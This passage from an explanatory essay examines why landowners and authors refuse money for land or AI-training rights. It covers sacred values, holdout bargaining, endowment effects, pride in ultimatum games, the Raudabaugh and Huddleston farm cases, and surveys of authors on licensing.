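The amounts at stake were very small, because each participant earned the average over all the statements, sold and unsold. With 62 statements, offering one more for sale at $1 added only about 80 cents to the expected payment, and a sale could never add more than about $1.60. Someone who would sign away a belief in God for $1,000 could easily have declined such a small amount, just like someone who would never sell. One participant asked $1 for every statement.

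Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 of the participants as they read the statements, before anyone had mentioned a sale. They reasoned that if a sacred value were simply worth a very large amount to its holder, it should produce the most activity in regions that calculate value. Instead, the statements that participants later declined to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier research had linked to judgments of right and wrong, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which it had linked to retrieving rules.

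This suggests that people were consulting a rule rather than working out a very high price. But both regions are also active during other kinds of thinking, so their activity doesn't prove that a person was applying a moral rule. Even if someone was applying a rule, that doesn't show how much money it would take to make them break it.

### Whether protected values give way

Other researchers doubt that people mean what they say about absolute values. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of cases in which violating such a value would do more good than harm. Tenbrunsel and colleagues report that participants were more willing to make trade-offs afterwards. Participants also cared about the size and likelihood of the violation. For instance, they found distributing genetically engineered wheat more acceptable if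 the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than if it was 1 in 10.

These results show that many people say "never" before they have thought about the exceptions, but not that the same people would take money. Someone who objects to engineered wheat because it might hurt people has less reason to object when the risk is tiny. An author who objects to AI training might likewise make an exception for a model that served only to help blind readers, and still refuse any fee to train one that writes novels.

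Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested whether people stand by sacred values when they stand to lose by doing so. They paired 212 graduate business students to negotiate a dispute over a forest. One student in each pair represented a lumber company with the right to cut down four groves of trees. The other represented a Native American tribe that held the land sacred. The pairs had to agree on how many groves the company would cut, how it would cut them, and how many educational facilities it would pay for.

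Before negotiating, some students wrote a passionate statement of the principles that would guide them, while the rest wrote about how they would approach the talks. If a pair reached no deal, the two sides would go to court. The researchers told each student that his or her side had either a 25 percent chance of losing there (a strong alternative to a deal) or a 75 percent chance (a weak one).

| Alternative to a deal | No agreement, after writing about principles | No agreement, after writing about approach |
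|---|---|---|
| Strong | 21% | 4% |
| Weak | 0% | 8% |

Writing about principles made deadlock more likely only when both sides had strong alternatives. The difference between 0 and 8 percent could easily be due to chance. Even the larger difference, between 4 and 21 percent, rests on few cases, one pair compared with about five. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people uphold sacred values when they have strong alternatives, and that such values are sometimes better called "pseudo-sacred."

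The students' instructions support a kinder reading. For the tribe, losing in court meant losing all four groves, so a 75 percent chance of losing meant an expected loss of three groves, and a 25 percent chance meant an expected loss of one. If the company offers to cut only two, a negotiator who cares only about saving trees should accept when the alternative is weak (a 75 percent chance of losing) and refuse when it is strong (25 percent), even though the negotiator's values are the same in both cases. In Tetlock's terms, the tribe's negotiator faces a tragic trade-off between some sacred trees and others. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge that a weak alternative may threaten a sacred value more than a concession would.

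A negotiator whose rule was never to consent to cutting would have refused in both situations, and the students don't seem to have followed such a rule. But they were playing a role in a negotiation class, and their scoring sheets assigned points to the sacred groves. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove and gained 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities made up for one grove. Anyone who tried to score well had to treat the groves as tradable.

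To test whether the values were sincere, the researchers would have needed to make deadlock more expensive for the negotiator without putting more trees at risk, for instance by raising only the legal fees. People who then gave up groves would have been trading a sacred value for money.

People who refuse payment and later accept it haven't necessarily lied about their values. If a farmer turns down millions and sells ten years later to avoid bankruptcy, his refusal had a limit, so it wasn't principled by the strict definition. But he may have been sincere, and may have given up a great deal before he reached that limit. Critics have good reason to doubt the word "never," but much less reason to think that people who use it are only after a better price.

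### Mervin Raudabaugh's farms

Mervin Raudabaugh, the Pennsylvania farmer who turned down $15.7 million from data-center developers, could afford to act on principle. He told reporters that refusing was no great economic sacrifice because he was already financially comfortable, according to La Nación's *Abuelo agricultor de EE.UU. rechazó vender su campo en US$15 millones*. The offer was also only verbal, so nobody knows whether the developers would have paid the full amount.

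He also gave up less than the difference between that offer and the roughly $1.9 million he received for the development rights, because he kept the land. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* explains that he can still sell the farms for agricultural use.

Pennsylvania farmland and buildings averaged $8,490 an acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026). At that price his 261 acres would be worth about $2.2 million, which lowers the sacrifice to about $11.6 million before tax. Land that nobody can build on usually sells for less than the average, so he probably gave up somewhat more.

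After refusing, Raudabaugh sold a conservation easement, a permanent restriction that binds every later owner. That sale is better evidence of his motives than the amount he turned down. Someone holding out for more money would not sign an easement, because it ends any chance of a better offer from a developer. Sullivan (2026) reports that real estate agents were still calling after the deal closed, so that chance was worth something. The easement also shuts out all developers, so distrust of one in particular doesn't explain it.

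Raudabaugh's own reasons concern the land and the people who live on it. His mother died in his arms in the barn where the family milked cows. Two large warehouses have replaced the house and barn on the farm where he was born. He said he had realized that another family could live on his land if nobody built there. These reasons make him most like the landowner who thinks of himself as a caretaker, which is how Swinehart, whose trust holds the easement, describes him.

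Raudabaugh did take money for the easement, and the amount may have influenced his decision. The trust usually pays about 35 percent of an easement's appraised value. His township, which has a tax fund for preserving land, paid the full value plus $2,500 an acre, or about $650,000 extra. Laura Brown, a township official, said the township could never have compensated him adequately without the fund. Nobody knows whether he would have signed for the usual 35 percent. But he could want fair pay for protecting his farms and still refuse to let anyone build on them at any price.

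### Artists who refuse generative AI

Some people refuse AI when nobody is offering them money. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, conducted between March and May 2024. Only one made a living mainly from art, so most had little income from it to protect. The researchers invited people with positive or negative views of generative AI, but those who responded were mostly critical, and the study can't show how common their views are.

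The artists gave several reasons. Many thought that AI companies had done wrong by training models on art without permission, and some worried that employers would use the models to replace artists. One participant, who writes fan fiction and embroiders, had once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. She felt guilty afterward and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values." Her one question can hardly have affected any artist's livelihood, but her own participation troubled her, as Baron and Spranca would expect of someone with a protected value.

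Other artists refused some uses of AI and accepted others. A science-fiction writer said she would never use AI to write her stories but had used it to edit pitch letters. This is consistent, because her rule was about the writing itself, and a pitch letter isn't part of the story.

Nobody offered these artists a fee for training rights, so the interviews can't show who would have accepted one. Their reasons suggest that some would have and others wouldn't. One digital artist thought a model trained with artists' consent would be more ethical. Another agreed consent would help a lot but still worried that people would use the model to make images that demean others. For artists like these, a fee might matter only after a company had asked permission or limited what its model can produce.

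A participant who works in ceramics and textiles stopped putting art online and now shows it only in person, partly because the artist doubted that companies would respect a request to opt out. But the artist also gives pottery to friends to remind them that they are loved. If Raz is right about friendship, an offer to buy the training rights to one of those pots could offend the artist even if it came from a company with a perfect record of honoring opt-outs.

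## Refusals made to get a better price

Holding out can work because the buyer doesn't know the owner's reservation price and has to guess it from what she says and does.

How long an owner waits to sell is one clue to the lowest price she would accept. Suppose a buyer offers $2 million each for two farms. One owner would sell for $1 million, the other for no less than $1.9 million, and both think there is a 10 percent chance that the buyer will give up if they wait a month. Selling now would gain the first owner $1 million and the second $100,000, so waiting costs them an average of $100,000 and $10,000 respectively. Because waiting costs less for the owner with the higher minimum price, delay gives the buyer some reason to raise the offer.

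The first owner can exploit this by waiting too, but she gains only if she expects the delay to raise the offer by more than about $111,000. She does better to sell now if she expects a raise of $50,000, and to wait if she expects $200,000. If both owners wait, the buyer learns nothing from the delay.

### Committing to a price

People can also hold out for a better price when neither side has anything to hide. The classic account is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows it. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he just says he won't pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would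 walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't easily get out of it. The seller might, for instance, pay the third person a small sum to cancel it.

A landowner can commit herself in a similar way by telling the whole county that she won't take less than $3 million, since she would then lose face by accepting $2 million. Moral language can make backing down more embarrassing. Schelling pointed out that this kind of commitment needs publicity, and that the other side may try to keep the negotiation private. Landowners who sign a developer's nondisclosure agreement find it harder to commit themselves this way, whatever the developer's reasons for asking them to sign.

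Payers also commit themselves to an offer. Schelling's examples include the excuse that a concession to one person would have to go to everyone. HarperCollins put itself in that position when it ruled out individual negotiation. A higher fee for one author would then have given several hundred others a reason to ask for the same.

Schelling acknowledged that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using these tactics on purpose. In one of his examples, a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A landowner who is truly furious may likewise attract better offers, even if she doesn't want them, than one who is calmly pretending.

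But a commitment improves the price only if the other side can meet it. Someone who says "not below $3 million" has told the buyer what to offer. If she says "not for any amount" instead, the buyer has no reason to offer more, unless the buyer doesn't believe her.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, modeled this idea formally. Two people demand shares of a fixed sum. If the demands add up to too much, each can stick to theirs or accept what the other has left them, with a loss that grows with the amount conceded. If the sum is $100 and the demands are $70 and $50, the second person can back down by $20 and take $30. If she loses the equivalent of $1 in pride or reputation for each dollar conceded, she is still $10 better off than with nothing. If she loses the equivalent of $2, she would be $10 worse off, so she sticks to her demand. An extreme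 demand can therefore backfire by making it too painful for the other side to give in.

Both people in the model know exactly what the other stands to gain, but they may still take several rounds to agree. In one type of delayed agreement, they start with extreme demands and soften them over time. An objector whose demands fall this way looks like someone holding out for a better price.

### Why some good deals fail

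In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can bring about every beneficial trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. The theorem applies when they can't be sure beforehand that a deal would benefit both, take part voluntarily, and receive no subsidy. The seller is tempted to overstate the lowest price she would accept, and the buyer to understate the highest price he would pay. Rewards large enough to make both of them honest would cost more than the total gains from their trades.

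Suppose an AI company would gain $7,000 from a book, and knows only that the lowest price the author would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10,000. If the company makes a single final offer of *p*, the author accepts with probability *p*/10,000, so the company's expected gain is (7,000 − *p*) × *p*/10,000, which is highest when *p* is $3,500. Authors whose lowest price is between $3,500 and $7,000 refuse that offer, although a higher one could have left both sides better off. As a result, half of the mutually beneficial deals fail.

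A cleverer procedure can do better, but some beneficial trades will still fail. Suppose the company's valuation is also private and equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10,000. Under the best procedure available, a trade happens only when the company values the book at least $2,500 more than the author does. About 44 percent of the beneficial trades fail, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so the trades that go through produce 84 percent of the possible gain.

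The theorem shows that two people who care only about money will sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit both, even when they bargain as well as anyone could. So a refusal that leaves both sides worse off does not prove that the objector cared about something besides money.

### The last parcel of land

The problem gets worse when a buyer needs many sellers at once. Suppose a developer needs ten parcels, each worth $1 million to its owner. The complete site is worth $15 million to the developer, so the project would create a gain of $5 million.

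Suppose a developer needs ten parcels and has bought nine for $1 million each, which could be resold for $9 million. All ten together are worth $15 million, so the tenth is worth up to $6 million to the developer. Its owner would have sold for $1 million at the start. If she and the developer split the difference, she gets $3.5 million, and if she bargains harder, she could take nearly all of the project's gain.

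Each of the ten owners would like to be the last to sell. If all of them ask for $3.5 million, the site costs $35 million and the project doesn't go ahead. To avoid being stuck with nine parcels, the developer could sign contracts that take effect only if every owner agrees. The last owner to sign can still demand up to $6 million, because without her agreement the developer can't buy any of the land.

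Her leverage depends on what the developer can do without her:

| If the tenth owner refuses, the developer can | Most the developer would pay her | Price if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Resell the nine parcels for $9 million | $6 million | $3.5 million |
| Resell them for only $4 million, having already cleared the land | $11 million | $6 million |
| Resell them for $9 million and earn $4 million at another site | $2 million | $1.5 million |
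| Resell them for $9 million and earn $5 million at another site | $1 million | $1 million |

In the second case the developer has sunk money into the site and would only break even after splitting the difference. In the last case the other site is just as good, so the owner can't get more than the land is worth to her. A substitute for the tenth parcel alone would also limit the price. If a neighbor's field would serve as well and costs $1.2 million, the tenth owner can get at most $1.2 million.

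In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009), participants played buyers and sellers in a land-assembly game. Sellers often held out, and on average earned more by doing so. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds to bargain, and less aggressively when delay cost them money. With several rounds, they eventually completed nearly all of the deals.

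Winn and McCarter (2018), in *Who's Holding Out?*, tested what happens when a land buyer has an alternative. Without one, participants lost about 18 percent of the available gain to delay and failed deals. When the buyer could turn to a substitute parcel, even a less valuable one, delay fell by more than a third, almost no deals failed, and the loss fell to under 12 percent. When buyers instead had the power of eminent domain, the loss was about 19 percent, because participants spent money trying to influence the official price and buyers forced sales on some owners who valued their land more than the buyers did.

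Winn and McCarter also found that when there was no alternative, buyers who offered too little caused much of the loss. People who blame greedy landowners for a stalled project may therefore be blaming the wrong party. However, the experimenters assigned the value of each parcel, and the participants had no personal ties to the land.

### Testing for a holdout

A holdout should sell once the price reaches the most she thinks she can get. She should also accept an offer she has already refused if she comes to believe that a deadline is real or that the buyer is about to go elsewhere, because she was only waiting for something better. An owner who finds the price too low would sell at a high enough price, but a deadline or the risk of losing the buyer wouldn't change her mind, since neither makes $1.5 million enough for a farm that is worth $2 million to her. A principled objector would refuse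 in all three cases.

These tests can be applied to the Huddleston family's case in Kentucky, but reports differ on what the family refused. Entrepreneur's *These Two Self-Described 'Country Hicks' Just Turned Down $26 Million*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, puts the separate offers to Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare, at a combined $26.48 million for 534 acres. The Guardian, as quoted by Farm Policy News, reports that two men brought Huddleston a contract in May 2025 offering $33 million for 650 acres.

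The second contract comes to about $51,000 an acre and the first to just under $50,000, so nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from the extra 116 acres. Nothing suggests that the family pushed the price up from $26 million to $33 million by refusing.

The timing of the family's withdrawal from the contract they had signed matters here. According to Entrepreneur, both women accepted the $26.48 million and withdrew when they learned that the buyer planned an AI data center. Hindustan Times' *In 2025, an AI data center plan put a Kentucky family’s farmland* relays the family's account to NBC News, in which they signed with the county's industrial development authority, heard about the data center from neighbors and asked to be released from the contract. Neither account quite matches Moneywise's *Kentucky farming family rejects $26M offer from mystery data center giant*,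 in which Bare refuses without hesitation.

If they did sign and then withdraw, the obvious reading is that they objected to the use of the land, but they might also have been holding out for a higher price. Bare's statements that AI could destroy the human race and that staying is a biblical duty fit the first reading. But anyone who learned that one of the world's largest companies wanted the land for a 2.2-gigawatt data center would also have learned that the buyer could pay far more. Owen McNeill, the county's top elected official, puts the initial investment at $15 billion, according to WVXU's *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (2026). At $50,000 an acre, all 2,900 acres of the eventual site would cost $145 million, about 1 percent of that investment.

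The women's later actions are better evidence. A holdout would have asked for more, but no news report has either woman naming a higher price. Instead, they campaigned against the project. Huddleston turned down the offer several times, according to LEX 18's *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*.

They also kept refusing after they lost their leverage. WVXU's *Data center near Maysville sparks debate about land use* (2026) reports McNeill saying that the county was competing with other regions for the project. The developer could therefore have left altogether, though in the end it only had to redraw its plans around owners who were willing to sell. Someone holding out for a better price who saw this coming should have hurried to accept. In May 2026, officials gave final approval to rezone 28 properties for the new site, according to Snyder's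 *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* (2026). Three months later, Huddleston was still telling reporters that money wouldn't change her mind. By then the company may no longer have wanted her land, which makes this later refusal weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

In October the county approved an agreement with a subsidiary of Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the public learned who the buyer was. Construction should begin within three years, according to LEX 18's *Residents at Meadowland Village face displacement*.

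The case of their neighbor Tim Grosser is closer to a direct test. He and his son Andy turned down $35,000 an acre for their cattle farm. Andy Grosser said in LEX 18's *Mason County family offered almost $8M for farm* that the developer's representatives had wanted an answer within about five days. Moneywise reports that the company later told Tim Grosser to name any price, so the deadline turned out not to be real. He declined to name one. Someone holding out for more money could have asked for the $60,000 an acre that Huddleston was offered, or ten times that, and lost nothing. His refusal is hard to explain as bargaining, though it may reflect love of the farm more than any view about AI.

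Other people in the county did get a better offer. LEX 18 reported that residents of a mobile home park on the site, whose landlord agreed to sell, were first offered $20,000 each to relocate and later $50,000. As tenants, they couldn't block the sale. Since their offer still rose after a few months, a landowner who wanted more money had good reason to wait.

### One book and a whole catalog

An author deciding whether to license a book for AI training is in a much weaker bargaining position than a landowner who holds the last parcel a developer needs, because the site may be useless without that parcel, while a training set without one novel is almost as good as one that includes it.

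Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 books are worth $100 million to an AI company, and that the value grows with the square root of the number of books, so that four times as many books are worth only twice as much. The average book is then worth $10,000 to the company. If one author refuses, the remaining 9,999 books are worth only about $5,000 less, so the company would pay her at most about $5,000. In the land example, by contrast, the last parcel was worth $6 million to the developer, compared with an average of $1.5 million.

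The difference arises because parcels of land make one another more valuable, while one book can substitute for another. Authors therefore gain by bargaining together, unlike a landowner, who gains by bargaining alone and last. If a publisher controls 3,600 of the 10,000 books and withholds them, the value to the company falls from $100 million to $80 million. That makes the publisher's catalog worth $20 million, or about $5,560 a book. If all 10,000 authors bargained as one, they could ask for up to $10,000 each.

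The publisher's advantage per book is fairly small in this example. Its larger advantage is that a company will pay lawyers to haggle over a $20 million license but not a $5,000 one. Both advantages shrink if the company can legally scan used copies instead.

A lone author does have leverage when the company has no good substitute. If a company wants to sell an assistant that writes in the style of one particular novelist, or an audiobook service built around one narrator's voice, other books or narrators are little help. Once the company has announced the product, that novelist or narrator is in a similar position to the owner of the tenth parcel. Another narrator who sounds similar enough would limit the price, just as the neighbor's field did.

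When a large publisher refuses a license, an observer should suspect bargaining first. A novelist who turns down a flat fee has less to gain by holding out against the company offering it, so her refusal is somewhat more likely to have another cause. She may still overestimate what her book is worth to the company, or be waiting for prices across the market to rise, as the agent Robert Gottlieb suggested they might.

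## Refusals because the offer is too low

An objector who isn't holding out for a better offer may still refuse one the payer considers generous, because it is below her reservation price, the lowest payment she would accept.

### Why owners ask for more than buyers would pay

In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. Other students had no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each of a range of prices. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money. The typical owner wanted just over $7, while the typical chooser preferred the cash once it passed about $3.

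The usual explanation is that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. Economists still argue about how general the effect is. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs among participants who had first practiced the pricing procedure, so part of the gap may come from confusion or from a habit of asking high when selling.

The gap between what sellers ask and what buyers offer seems to be larger when the sellers made the thing themselves. Law professors Christopher Buccafusco and Christopher Sprigman entered paintings in a contest with a $100 prize and let people trade the chance of winning. Painters asked for roughly four times what buyers offered and nearly twice what owners of someone else's painting asked.

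Wealth can widen the gap further. An author who earns $20,000 a year couldn't pay an AI company $30,000 to leave her books alone, but she might honestly refuse to license them for less than that. The law determines which price matters. The company has to meet her asking price if it needs her permission, but if it may train on any copy it buys, she could keep her books out only by paying.

An employee who sets a licensing fee by asking what the company should pay for a book is thinking as a buyer. The resulting offer can be too low for the author even if neither is trying to take advantage of the other.

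### What the payment leaves out

If an older novel earns its author $100 a year, a fee of $2,500 equals 25 years of royalties. She may still refuse it because her next novel will have to compete with machine-written ones. She may also dislike losing control over who imitates her style, or worry about what the model will do to other writers.

These losses are real, but one author's refusal may not prevent them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 novelists each license a book, and the resulting model costs each of them $3,000 in future sales. The total loss is $30 million, or $3,000 per book. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of books, each license costs its own author 30 cents and the other authors a combined $2,999.70.

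An author who considers only her own sales would therefore accept almost any fee. An author who cares about her colleagues' losses as much as her own would refuse anything below $3,000. Her reason is moral but, like the insulted plumber, she would accept a high enough offer. If all 10,000 authors accept $2,500, each ends up $500 worse off, even though each gained by her own decision to sign.

Payment can also change how much of their business creators lose. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI-generated content based on the work of both. If a creator leaves, the platform can no longer train on her work.

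When the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays, so it keeps the price of human-made work low. When the platform has to share its AI revenue with the creators, the weaker one stays even if nobody buys her work. The platform can then raise the price of human-made work and steer customers toward the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

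The effect is large with the values that the paper uses as an illustration:

| | No pay for training | Creators share AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of sales | 60% | 92.5% |
| Better creator's share of sales | 35% | 7.5% |
| Weaker creator's share of sales | 5% | 0% |

Both creators still earn more when the platform pays them. Customers are worse off, because human-made work costs more and the AI is priced at the most they will pay for it. The paper's title could therefore mislead an author who is deciding whether to take the money. In this model, a creator who cares only about income should accept, but one who wants people to read her books has a reason to refuse even though she would earn less.

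The result is theoretical, and it depends on conditions that don't hold for many authors. The platform in the model can't sell AI content without the creators' work, whereas a company that trains on thousands of novels doesn't need any particular one. The creators in the model also receive a share of AI revenue, which grows as the AI improves. A flat fee like HarperCollins's doesn't grow, so an author who took it could lose sales to AI content without getting a share of the revenue from that content.

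### Turning down an unequal share

Some people refuse an offer that would leave them better off because the other side would gain much more. Economists have studied this since 1982 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Proposers commonly offer 40 to 50 percent. Responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

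A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may dislike the unequal result, or she may resent the person who proposed it. In 2003, the economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives by having proposers choose between offering 2 points out of 10 and one alternative, which the researchers varied. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 44 percent of responders rejected the 2 points, compared with 9 percent when the only alternative was to offer nothing. The payoffs from accepting were identical, so most of the rejections depended on what the offer showed about the proposer.

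Rejecting a split in the ultimatum game also punishes the proposer, but an author can hardly punish a large AI company by withholding one book. Her position is closer to the responder's in the impunity game, where a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share and the proposer keeps his. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues reported in 2009 that 30 to 40 percent of responders still rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection.

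Pride explains those refusals better than spite or a dislike of inequality does. Spite can't explain them, because the proposer lost nothing, and a dislike of inequality can't, because they made the outcome more unequal. The responders seem to have found it degrading to accept, even in private. Yamagishi's group suggested that anger commits people to a consistent way of acting, which protects their integrity and, over time, their reputation.

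Comparing the two games gives a rough idea of how common each motive is. About half of those who rejected unfair offers in the ordinary game would presumably have accepted them if refusing didn't hurt the proposer, and the rest would have refused anyway.

Enough money usually overcomes pride too. In an experiment in northeast India that Steffen Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, participants rejected almost no low offers when the sum to be divided was worth about 1,600 hours of work. Someone who would turn down $2 out of $10 out of pride may well take $20,000 out of $100,000. HarperCollins's $2,500 offer was somewhere in between, worth several weeks' income to a typical full-time author.

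### When self-esteem rules out a deal

Bénabou and Tirole built a model in which pride prevents a deal even though both sides know exactly what it is worth. Two partners have to decide whether to stay together and how to divide their joint income. Each is either strong or weak, and the income is high only if both are strong, so if it is low, at least one of them is to blame.

Suppose a strong partner and a weak one would earn $150,000 a year together. Alone, the strong partner would earn $100,000 and the weak one $40,000, so together they earn an extra $10,000. The strong partner won't accept less than $100,000, which leaves at most $50,000 for the weak one. If the weak partner cared only about money, she would accept anything above $40,000.

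The model also assumes that people enjoy looking forward to a good income, and that they tend to forget who contributed what and later work it out from how the negotiation ended.

If the weak partner accepts the smaller share, she will later conclude that she was the weak one and look forward to $50,000. If she demands the larger share, the partnership breaks up. She will later remember only that each of them claimed to be the strong one, so she will think there is an even chance that she was right. She will look forward to $70,000, the average of $100,000 and $40,000, but will actually earn $40,000.

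Suppose a dollar of anticipation is worth as much to her as a dollar of income. Accepting $50,000 is then worth $100,000 to her, half in income and half in anticipation. Refusing is worth $110,000, with $40,000 in income and $70,000 in anticipation. She would need $55,000 to accept, and the strong partner would rather leave than pay that.

More generally, the lowest payment she will accept is

[*v* + *s*(*λv* + (1 − *λ*)*m*)] / (1 + *s*)

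*v* is what she would really earn alone ($40,000), and *m* is what she would hope to earn if she forgot the facts ($70,000). *s* is the weight she puts on anticipation, and *λ* is the chance that she will remember who was weak. If she is certain to forget, a deal is possible only when *s* is at most one half. If she has an even chance of remembering and *s* is 1, her price falls to $47,500 and the partners can stay together.

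Two weak partners can also fail to agree. With the same numbers and no memory of the facts, each would get $75,000 from an equal split and $40,000 alone. They will still break up if anticipation matters more than 1.4 times as much as income, because each wants to believe that the other was the problem.

When the strong and weak partners split up, the weak one's hopes rise $30,000 above what she will earn, and the strong one's fall by the same amount. These changes cancel out, and $10,000 of real income is lost. Bénabou and Tirole note that self-confidence may be worth the lost income if it helps people persevere at something difficult, such as looking for better work.

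One suggestion is that people who lose from an economic reform may reject compensation because they don't want to see themselves as losers who depend on "handouts." An author whose older books have stopped selling might refuse a fee for training rights for a similar reason, if she takes it as a sign that the books have no better future. That would raise the lowest fee she would accept without giving her any objection to AI. In the example, the weak partner refused $50,000 out of pride and would have accepted $55,000.

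#### A laboratory test

Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, tested a related idea with 190 participants at the University of Lausanne. Half took an easy general-knowledge quiz and half a hard one. People tend to overrate themselves on easy tasks because they overlook that everyone else finds them easy too. On average, participants placed themselves two ranks too high in a group of 24 after the easy quiz, and more than a rank and a half too low after the hard one.

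The researchers then paired the participants at random. Pairs who had done well on average had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the others had 20. Each person learned whether they had done better or worse than their partner. The two had ten minutes to agree on a split by exchanging offers over a computer. If they failed, neither got any of the money.

| Quiz | Sum to divide | Pairs | Failed to agree |
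|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 francs | 25 | 28% |
| Easy | 39 francs | 22 | 0% |
| Hard | 20 francs | 20 | 5% |
| Hard | 39 francs | 28 | 4% |

Overall, 15 percent of pairs failed after the easy quiz and 4 percent after the hard one. That is seven failures against two, a difference chance could plausibly explain (*p* = 0.076, even on a one-sided test). The concentration of failures among overconfident pairs with the smaller sum is harder to attribute to chance. These pairs also conceded the least. Some of those that failed narrowed their differences for five minutes, got stuck, and then moved further apart in the last minute, even though they needed a deal to earn anything.

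This pattern matches the model's prediction that trouble comes when poor results leave someone to blame. But Colzani and Santos-Pinto assumed that participants were protecting their self-esteem and did not measure whether they were. After the easy quiz, people also thought that a neutral arbitrator would award them more, so they may have refused because they sincerely believed they had earned a bigger share. They also had only half as much to lose as the pairs with 39 francs.

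### What authors answer when nobody is paying

Surveys of authors seem to show that low offers explain only a small part of the refusals, because many authors say they would refuse any amount. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, conducted in November and December 2024. Seventy-nine percent said they would not allow AI training on their existing works, with or without compensation, and 77 percent said the same about their future works.

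Most of the authors who would allow training wanted to be paid, and they could name any minimum. For existing works, half of them named less than $1,000 per work, and only 14 percent wanted more than $10,000. These were presumably Australian dollars, so HarperCollins's offer of 2,500 US dollars would have met the minimum of most authors who named one.

Liang and colleagues argue that if the refusals were purely commercial, authors should have been more willing to license old works than new ones. This is reasonable for an author worried about the sales of a particular book, but less convincing for one who expects AI to take her future work, since an old book can help train a competing model as well as a new one can. Seventy percent of respondents thought it at least possible that AI would replace or greatly reduce some of their current income.

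Draft2Digital, a company that distributes books for independent authors and small presses, surveyed its users in August 2024 and received thousands of replies (*2024 AI Training Survey Results*, 2024). Respondents imagined that they had written a 75,000-word novel and that a car company wanted to use it, with thousands of other books, to train a language model for internal office software. They then chose the lowest price at which they would consider licensing it. In a second version, the model would power an app called AutoFiction, which would write customers stories about themselves and their cars in the style of their favorite author.

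| Minimum price per book | Office software | AutoFiction |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| $100 or more | 39.3% | 30.9% |
| More than $5,000 (included in the row above) | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| No amount would ever be enough | 49.5% | 62.8% |

At least 13 percent of respondents would accept some price for the office software but no price for AutoFiction. AutoFiction would both compete with authors and imitate them, so we can't tell from their answers whether these respondents feared losing sales or objected to being imitated.

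Some people in the survey also seem not to have meant "never" literally. Before they saw these examples, 76 percent said they would withhold their rights if the model supported a competing use or another use they found objectionable. Yet 37.2 percent then chose a price for AutoFiction. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13 percent of them ruled out such a deal and soon afterward chose a price for one.

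Draft2Digital's staff read several hundred explanations from people who had chosen "no amount" for the office software. They sorted the main reasons as follows:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| AI companies are unethical or untrustworthy | 25% |
| AI harms creative workers and people in general | 25% |
| Ethical objections to AI | 19% |
| The work is mine and I worked hard for it | 10% |
| AI has no place in creative work | 8% |
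| Other | 14% |

The largest groups of reasons include distrust and fear of harm. An author who distrusts today's AI companies might accept an offer from a better one, and someone who fears harm might accept stricter limits on use. So "no amount" includes people who would change their answer if something other than the money changed. When people refuse to name a price because they object to the payer, the question or the form of payment, economists who use surveys to value things call the refusal a protest response.

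The Authors Guild found the same sensitivity to terms in a survey of more than 2,400 authors, a follow-up to one it published in May 2023. If authors could control whether their work appeared in a model's output, and were paid extra when it was recognizable, 38 percent would license it, 33 percent would not and 29 percent didn't know. If the AI company could not block requests to imitate an author or prevent significant use of the work in outputs, 78 percent would refuse. Thirty-five percent wanted an annual fee for as long as the model was in use, and only 8 percent thought a single payment would be enough.

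British authors sound far more willing. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers in the UK, surveyed 13,574 of its members. About 81 percent would welcome a collective license for AI training, according to Publishers Weekly, and 72 percent wanted to keep the right to opt out. Members weren't necessarily against training if they had given permission (91 percent) and were paid fairly (96 percent).

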